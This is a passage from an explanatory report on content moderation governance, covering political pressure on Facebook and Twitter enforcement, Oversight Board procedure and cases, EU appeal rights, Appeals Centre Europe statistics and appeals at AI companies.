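Political reasons and practical ones can be hard to tell apart. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee that the company should have acted more forcefully against Stop the Steal, the movement that denied Trump's defeat. But he thought a general ban on election denial would have been indefensible, because so much of the right-wing media was taking part. Either a lobbyist or an enforcer who doubted that reviewers could apply the ban might have opposed it for that reason.

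Frances Haugen worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which dealt with election misinformation and similar risks. In her memoir, *The Power of One* (2023), she writes that the company broke up the team a month after the 2020 election. Facebook replied that it had moved the staff into a larger group so other parts of the company could use their work. Both accounts may be true, but the change made it harder to say who was responsible for election risks.

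Facebook changed how it ranked posts about politics and health, which reduced the spread of false claims. According to an employee's notes from April 2020, which were among the documents Haugen took with her, Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it meant a significant loss of engagement. The notes are a colleague's summary of his view, so they are weaker evidence than an email from him. Zuckerberg later called it "deeply illogical" to suggest that Facebook promotes angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. He was responding to a broader accusation, so his statement doesn't settle whether he refused to extend the change.

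Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on Facebook's relations with governments until 2017, makes more serious allegations in *Careless People* (2025) and in a complaint to US regulators. One concerns Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman in New York who was accusing Communist Party officials of corruption. Facebook restricted his accounts in 2017, while it was trying to enter China. The company said he had published other people's personal information, and its top lawyer told the Senate that it had followed its regular procedures. The Washington Post, which read the complaint, reported that Facebook had acted after pressure from a senior Chinese official.

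Guo may well have broken the rule, but the important question is whether Facebook would have looked at his accounts, or punished him as severely, if the official hadn't asked. Comparing his case with other complaints about personal information would help answer that.

Meta says it dismissed Wynn-Williams for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that her book mixes old claims with false accusations about its executives. It also says its interest in China was never a secret and that it dropped its plans. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting the book because she had probably broken an agreement not to disparage the company. The arbitrator did not rule on whether her claims were true.

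### What 33 practitioners said

Executives also intervene in cases that never make the news. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports on six online workshops held in summer 2022 with 33 people who worked on or studied content moderation. Participants listed obstacles to doing it well, mapped how it currently works, and then planned a better system.

Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, said that foreign governments often asked her team to remove "fake accounts" that were real accounts criticising them. Leadership sometimes told staff to remove the accounts to appease the government, though the company might also push back, depending on the country. If staff recorded these removals as action against fake accounts, anyone counting them later would see no sign of political pressure.

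Del Harvey, who had left Twitter by then, also took part. She and a researcher at Meta drew a map of how cases reach moderators, which included "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite", meaning the top executives. Harvey recalled that Dick Costolo, a former chief executive of Twitter, heard from friends that users needed only a mute button, so the company planned to remove blocking. She told him it was "the dumbest idea", and the change lasted about six hours. Harvey was the specialist in this dispute, whereas in Navaroli's account she is the executive who ignores the specialists.

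Other participants said information rarely reached senior leaders. Jan Smole, who had worked at TikTok and Facebook, found it "super hard" to convince chief executives of anything learned lower down. A data scientist said that companies kept contractors apart from other employees, who had little idea what the contractors did. An executive in such a company may not know about a problem, but by Thompson's test that is a weak excuse if the executive has the power to change who talks to whom.

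Blackwell works in the industry herself and recruited people she already knew, partly because talking to a stranger could have put their jobs at risk. Most participants were Western, white and highly educated, and the study largely leaves out outsourced moderators. The workshops also began by asking participants to list obstacles, which naturally invites complaints. They are good evidence that executives and governments influence individual cases, but not of how often this happens.

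### Keeping public affairs out of enforcement

Singh's case is a strong argument for separating enforcement from public affairs. The staff who judged his posts had reached a conclusion, and someone whose job depended on good relations with his party argued against it. A company can prevent this by giving public affairs staff no vote on whether a user broke the rules and by not having enforcement staff report to them.

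Twitter's experience suggests that separating trust and safety from lobbying isn't enough to keep political pressure out of moderation decisions. Harvey ran trust and safety and wasn't responsible for lobbying, yet Navaroli thought fear of Republican complaints shaped Harvey's decisions. An executive can foresee that banning a president will cause trouble without a lobbyist's advice. The two functions also weren't fully separate, because Gadde oversaw both.

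Separation would have helped more with a 2020 tweet by Senator Tom Cotton, which Navaroli's team judged to be a violation. Public affairs staff contacted his office, and Twitter discussed letting him delete the tweet and post an edited version. The leadership deliberated for hours, then overrode the team's recommendation because so much time had passed and, it said, the damage was already done.

Twitter already had a better procedure for most prominent users. Someone with authority approved the penalty first, and staff then gave public affairs and communications colleagues four hours' notice so that they could prepare for complaints. Four hours is a long time for a dangerous post to stay up, but staff could skip the wait in urgent cases, as when Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani tweeted someone's private phone number.

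Public affairs staff sometimes know things that should affect a decision. In May 2021, police in Delhi visited Twitter's offices after the company labelled a tweet by a spokesman for India's ruling party as manipulated media. If enforcing a rule could lead to the arrest of local employees, whoever makes the decision needs to know. Public affairs staff can describe the risk in writing without judging whether the post broke the rule.

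Companies can reasonably leave a few decisions to executives. Banning a sitting president can affect an entire country and the future of the company, and a policy team has no authority to accept those risks on everyone's behalf. Personal politics or pressure from hundreds of angry colleagues can also sway the team's members. Even Navaroli spent two months asking her superiors for a clear decision, rather than asking for her team to have the last word. On 6 January she had to make the decision herself because they wouldn't.

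Politicians and advertisers can reach executives more easily than anyone else at the company, so executives shouldn't decide every case involving someone famous. The enforcement team could apply the rules to prominent users as it does to everyone else, and send executives only the cases whose consequences go well beyond the post. An executive who overrides the team should sign the decision and explain it. If the override creates a new exception, it should apply to other users too. Twitter did change the rule for everyone when it deleted the "go back" example, but it would have been more honest to explain why.

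A company could also check whether politics is affecting its decisions by giving reviewers in another office the same post without the author's name or party. The reviewers would still need to know that the author was a head of state, because a president's words can move a crowd in a way a stranger's can't. If they disagree with the executive, the executive should have to explain the difference by something other than the author's party.

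## Appeals and outside review

Users can usually ask a company to reconsider its decision, and a few can then take the case to someone outside the company. Users may know things that no employee does, such as what a joke meant or who was in a photograph. Whether this knowledge helps them depends on who hears the appeal and what that person can change.

### Who hears an appeal

Most large platforms include an appeal link in the penalty notice. According to TSPA's *User Appeals*, the appeal usually goes through the same tools and systems as the first decision, often to the same team. This keeps the two stages consistent, so one doesn't keep restoring what the other removed. But a second reviewer who sees only what the first one saw is likely to repeat the mistake, as happened with the Argentine poem.

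A company can reduce this risk by letting users explain themselves. The user who wrote about the town hall could mention the local history page and the old doors. Other users would lie or abuse the staff, and reading all the explanations takes time. A longer form also discourages people with good cases who doubt that anyone will read what they write.

Some platforms let the person who reported a post appeal if the company leaves it up. Others accept only a "disagreement report", which the company may learn from but doesn't promise to act on.

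TSPA says automation in appeals is often limited to sorting the queue, making low-impact decisions and handling users who have abused the system, because appeals are supposed to catch mistakes from earlier stages. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case about a banned account. Many commenters, however, thought no person had been involved even in their appeals, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment. But the Board is surely right that an appeal achieves little if it repeats "the same automated process" with the same information.

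### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are mistakes, so its error rate is 10%. It could offer a long appeal form or a single button. More people would use the button, including many whose posts broke the rules. If the company decides every appeal correctly, the results might look like this:

| | Appeals from 100 wrongly penalised users | Appeals from 900 rightly penalised users | Reversal rate |
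|---|---|---|---|
| Long form | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Single button | 80 | 450 | 15% |

Neither reversal rate is close to 10%. The company with the appeal button corrects twice as many mistakes as the company with the long form, but its reversal rate is about a third as high. A journalist who compared the two rates could easily conclude that the company with the long form was more careless.

Appeal reviewers make mistakes too. If they were right only 80% of the time, the company with the long form would restore 32 of the 40 harmless posts and 9 of the 45 harmful ones. Its reversal rate would be 48%, almost the same as before, but more than a fifth of the reversals would be wrong.

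A rule change can also raise the reversal rate. Companies can judge an appeal under the current rules even if the penalty came under the old ones, so they don't have to train reviewers in rules they no longer use. The first reviewer may therefore have been right at the time, even if the decision is reversed. Reversal rates are still useful for spotting a rule that suddenly produces many successful appeals, but measuring the error rate requires a random sample of decisions, including those that users didn't appeal.

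### How the Oversight Board takes a case

Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads who lose an internal appeal can ask the Oversight Board to hear the case, and Meta can refer cases itself. Such a board is unusual among major social networks, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. The Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024) sets out the procedure:

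1. The Board's staff filter the appeals and give a committee of members a longlist, from which it chooses a shortlist.
2. Meta's lawyers can exclude cases that the bylaws make ineligible, for example because a decision could lead to criminal liability or action by a government.
3. The committee selects cases by majority vote if it can't reach a consensus. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a majority of the full Board can overrule it.
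4. A panel of five members, including at least one from the region concerned, studies Meta's reasons, any statement from the user, outside research and public comments. It can ask Meta for more information, though Meta may decline.
5. The panel tries to agree but can decide by majority. Every member of the panel must vote.
6. All Board members review the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel.
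7. The Board publishes the decision after Meta has checked it for privacy problems. It aims to finish within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

Meta must follow the Board's decision on the post. Facebook (2020) promised to do so within seven days and to treat identical posts the same way where feasible. The Board's recommendations about rules and procedures aren't binding, but Meta has to respond to them publicly.

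Meta also reviews a case again when the Board brings it to Meta's attention. If Meta reverses its decision, the Board can issue a short "summary decision" that explains the error. A panel approves the summary decision without the full Board, and it doesn't set a precedent (Oversight Board, *Hateful memes video montage*, 2024).

Outside review can lead a company to correct a mistake that every internal review missed. The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* describes a video that an Indian news organisation posted on Facebook in November 2025, which showed a woman confronting a man who was groping her on a bus. The caption praised her and criticised the bystanders. Frontline reviewers, additional reviewers and policy experts all found that the post broke the rule on sexual exploitation, and another reviewer rejected the appeal. The post had qualified all along for Meta's exception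 for posts that raise awareness, but Meta restored the video, with a warning screen and an age limit, only after the Board had selected the case.

The Board decided this case together with one from Brazil, in which a woman had filmed a man holding his genitals through his clothes on a bus. Meta's internal guidance required reviewers to remove such a video if it identified the man, even if the user had posted it to condemn him, but the public version of the rule suggested otherwise. An appeal reviewer bound by the same guidance couldn't have resolved this conflict, because that required authority over the guidance itself.

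### A split decision on a deepfake

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video of a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. The councillor and another person reported it as bullying. Meta's software didn't prioritize the post for human review, and no one at Meta looked at it during the appeals. The other person then appealed to the Oversight Board.

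Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains why the company left the video up. Its rule against manipulated images protects private adults, but not adult public figures. Meta read the remark as a claim about some refugees, and its hate speech rule would forbid a claim about all or most of them. It also thought the video was probably meant to be funny and unlikely to deceive the public on an important matter, so it didn't label it as AI-made.

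In its September 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video. The majority found that the video accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought it targeted the politician's supposed opinions, and that political speech should have more protection.

The two readings are compatible. The video's creator could have been ridiculing the councillor by making her repeat a slander about refugees. The question is then whether the rule should allow the slander when its purpose is to attack someone else. The minority has a point that voters need room to mock politicians, but its argument would be stronger if the councillor had actually said the words.

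The members also disagreed about what should happen if the video wasn't hate speech. The majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred a milder label, while another would have removed the video because the harm was serious and Meta rarely applies its labels. If the Board had announced only that it had overturned Meta, nobody outside it would have known about these disagreements. Because the Board gave its reasons, Meta's policy staff can see that the video came down because of what it said about refugees, and that most members wouldn't remove a fake video of a politician merely for being fake.

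### What the Board has changed

The Oversight Board hears very few cases. It gives each disputed post its own number, and the 2026 numbers on its list of decisions had reached 51 by the autumn. It picks cases for their importance and value as precedents, under its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024).

Review by the Oversight Board is also slow. The Board selected the deepfake case on 21 May and published its decision 119 days later, about ten months after the user had posted the video. Few people are still arguing about a post by then. The delay is more tolerable if the decision improves the rule for later posts, but that depends on recommendations that Meta can refuse.

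The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that 74% are implemented, in progress, or described by Meta as things it already does. The last group shouldn't count as evidence of the Board's influence, and work in progress may never be finished. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, but that figure can include refusals.

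Some changes are easier to verify. Meta began labelling content created or altered by AI, which the Oversight Board lists as a result of its advice. Meta also made its notices more specific when it removes posts after a government reports them as illegal. Over one year, the share of affected users it notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). These figures come from Meta, and it might have made some of the changes without the Board's advice.

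The Indian bus video shows how a new rule can fail in practice. After a similar case in 2022, the Board asked Meta to create an exception for videos that raise awareness of sexual harassment, and Meta did. Only specialised teams could apply the exception, as the Board had recommended. The 2025 video reached Meta's policy experts, but they misapplied the exception. The Board now wants broader exceptions and clearer guidance, though the Indian case suggests that Meta should also find out why its experts made this mistake.

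Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta's money, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* notes. Perez (2026), in *Meta’s Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency*, reports that the Board recently received more funding to continue through 2028. A separate trust handles the money, and members can lose their seats only for breaking the Board's code of conduct. This protects a member who votes against Meta in one case, but Meta could still decline to fund the Board for another term. Outsiders can't see whether members soften their criticism with that in mind, though their willingness to overturn Meta in public is some evidence that they don't.

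In December 2025, after five years of work, the Board admitted to frustrations but said it had made Meta more transparent and accountable, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Its record supports a modest version of that claim, since it has changed some of Meta's rules and exposed how others work, but it can't provide a remedy for most users.

### What European law requires

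The European Union's Digital Services Act normally requires a service that stores users' content to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their post or suspends their account. The statement must identify the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the outcome.

Online platforms, except small ones, must also give users at least six months after a decision to challenge it through a free internal complaint system. People who reported a post can use the system too if the platform refuses to act. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't rely on automation alone to make them. The law doesn't specify how much review staff must do, so a platform might argue that having an employee approve hundreds of software recommendations an hour is enough, which would defeat the purpose of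 the rule.

Users can take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions, and users can still go to court. These bodies can help far more people than the Oversight Board can, but they have less power over each case.

### Reviews and defaults at Appeals Centre Europe

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff check whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre took 65 days on average to decide a case.

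It ruled for the user in 9,092 of its 10,285 decisions, or 88%. But 7,378 of those were default decisions, which it makes when a platform doesn't supply the content. Appeals Centre Europe examined the content in the remaining 2,907 cases and overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions, or 59%. The three main types of dispute had very different results:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
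|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | About 2,160 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Content the platform removed | About 590 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A suspended account | About 130 | 35% | About 5,000 |

Disputes about suspended accounts so often end in default decisions partly because only the platform can supply the evidence. If a post is still online, the centre can open the user's link and judge the post without the platform's help. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. A default decision doesn't show that Meta was wrong to suspend the account, and the account stays suspended unless Meta chooses to restore it.

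Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. YouTube gave another reason in October 2025, telling reporters that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data (Black Belt News Network, 2025). YouTube and the centre have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun sending content, which suggests that the obstacle was real but could be overcome.

The 63% reversal rate for content left up is also easy to misread, because three organisations that campaign against hatred or promote fair reporting submitted more than 1,000 of those cases, nearly half the total. They were looking for posts that broke the rules, so one would expect a high rate. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' software had missed or that nobody had assessed. A platform could use that result to decide where it needs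 more Slovak-speaking reviewers.

Winning a case often doesn't change what the platform does. The centre knows of only a handful of these organisations' cases in which a platform carried out its decision, though platforms don't consistently report what they do with its decisions. In March 2026 it reviewed 20 Instagram comments about a football match, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys, and found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, but several stayed online. Its successes include a Czech photographer's picture, which Facebook restored about three months after the complaint.

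### Mistakes that nobody can appeal

People can complain about a post that a platform leaves up only if they know about it, and even then, getting it reviewed may take luck. The banned account in the Oversight Board's 2026 case had more than 70,000 followers on Instagram, and two of its posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta didn't review either threat until she complained to employees she knew. It removed only a post that insulted her after her first complaint, then found the threats and banned the account after another.

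By then she had gone to the police herself, and Meta gave this as its reason for not contacting them. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised the delay, and pointed out that a user without her connections would have had no recourse. The Board's rules don't let it take account appeals from users, so it learned of the delay only because Meta had referred the ban for review. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered principles rather than formal recommendations.

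The people in danger often know even less than the journalist did. If the town hall post had been a real plan and the company had dismissed it, the clerks in the building would not have been told of any decision they could appeal. Decisions about private chatbot conversations are even harder for outsiders to challenge, because only the user and the company can see the conversation. Jesse Van Rootselaar could have asked OpenAI to reconsider her ban, but nobody at the school in Tumbler Ridge could have asked whether the company had been too lenient.

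An appeal is also a poor remedy for a mistaken report to the police, because the person may never learn which company reported them.

Outside reviewers could examine a random sample of closed cases instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose a company gave them 300 cases in which at least one employee had wanted to call the police but the company decided not to. If the reviewers would have reported 60 of those people, the company would learn that its threshold was much higher than theirs, though not which was better. The sample should also include people the company did report, or the reviewers would look only for missed threats. Strangers would have to read very private conversations, so the company should remove names and bind the reviewers to secrecy.

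### Appeals at AI companies

No outside body appears to offer this kind of review for AI companies' bans and police referrals. The Oversight Board covers Meta's social networks, and Appeals Centre Europe's list of platforms doesn't include chatbots such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says European users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the company's internal complaint system, and mentions out-of-court disputes. The letter covers ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalogue of custom chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but doesn't say which decisions qualify. The Digital Services Act's complaint rules apply to services that spread users' content to the public. A custom chatbot in a public catalogue fits that description much better than a private conversation, so a user banned over private messages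 may not have the same rights of appeal.

These rights wouldn't apply to a decision not to call the police, because no user has a penalty to contest and no outsider has filed a report. Courts can examine such a decision, as the plaintiffs suing OpenAI hope they will, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

Publishing figures regularly would give outsiders something to examine sooner. In the journalist's case, the Oversight Board called on platforms to publish how many disabled accounts they refer to law enforcement, which policies those accounts violated, and a breakdown by region and language. An AI company could publish the same figures.
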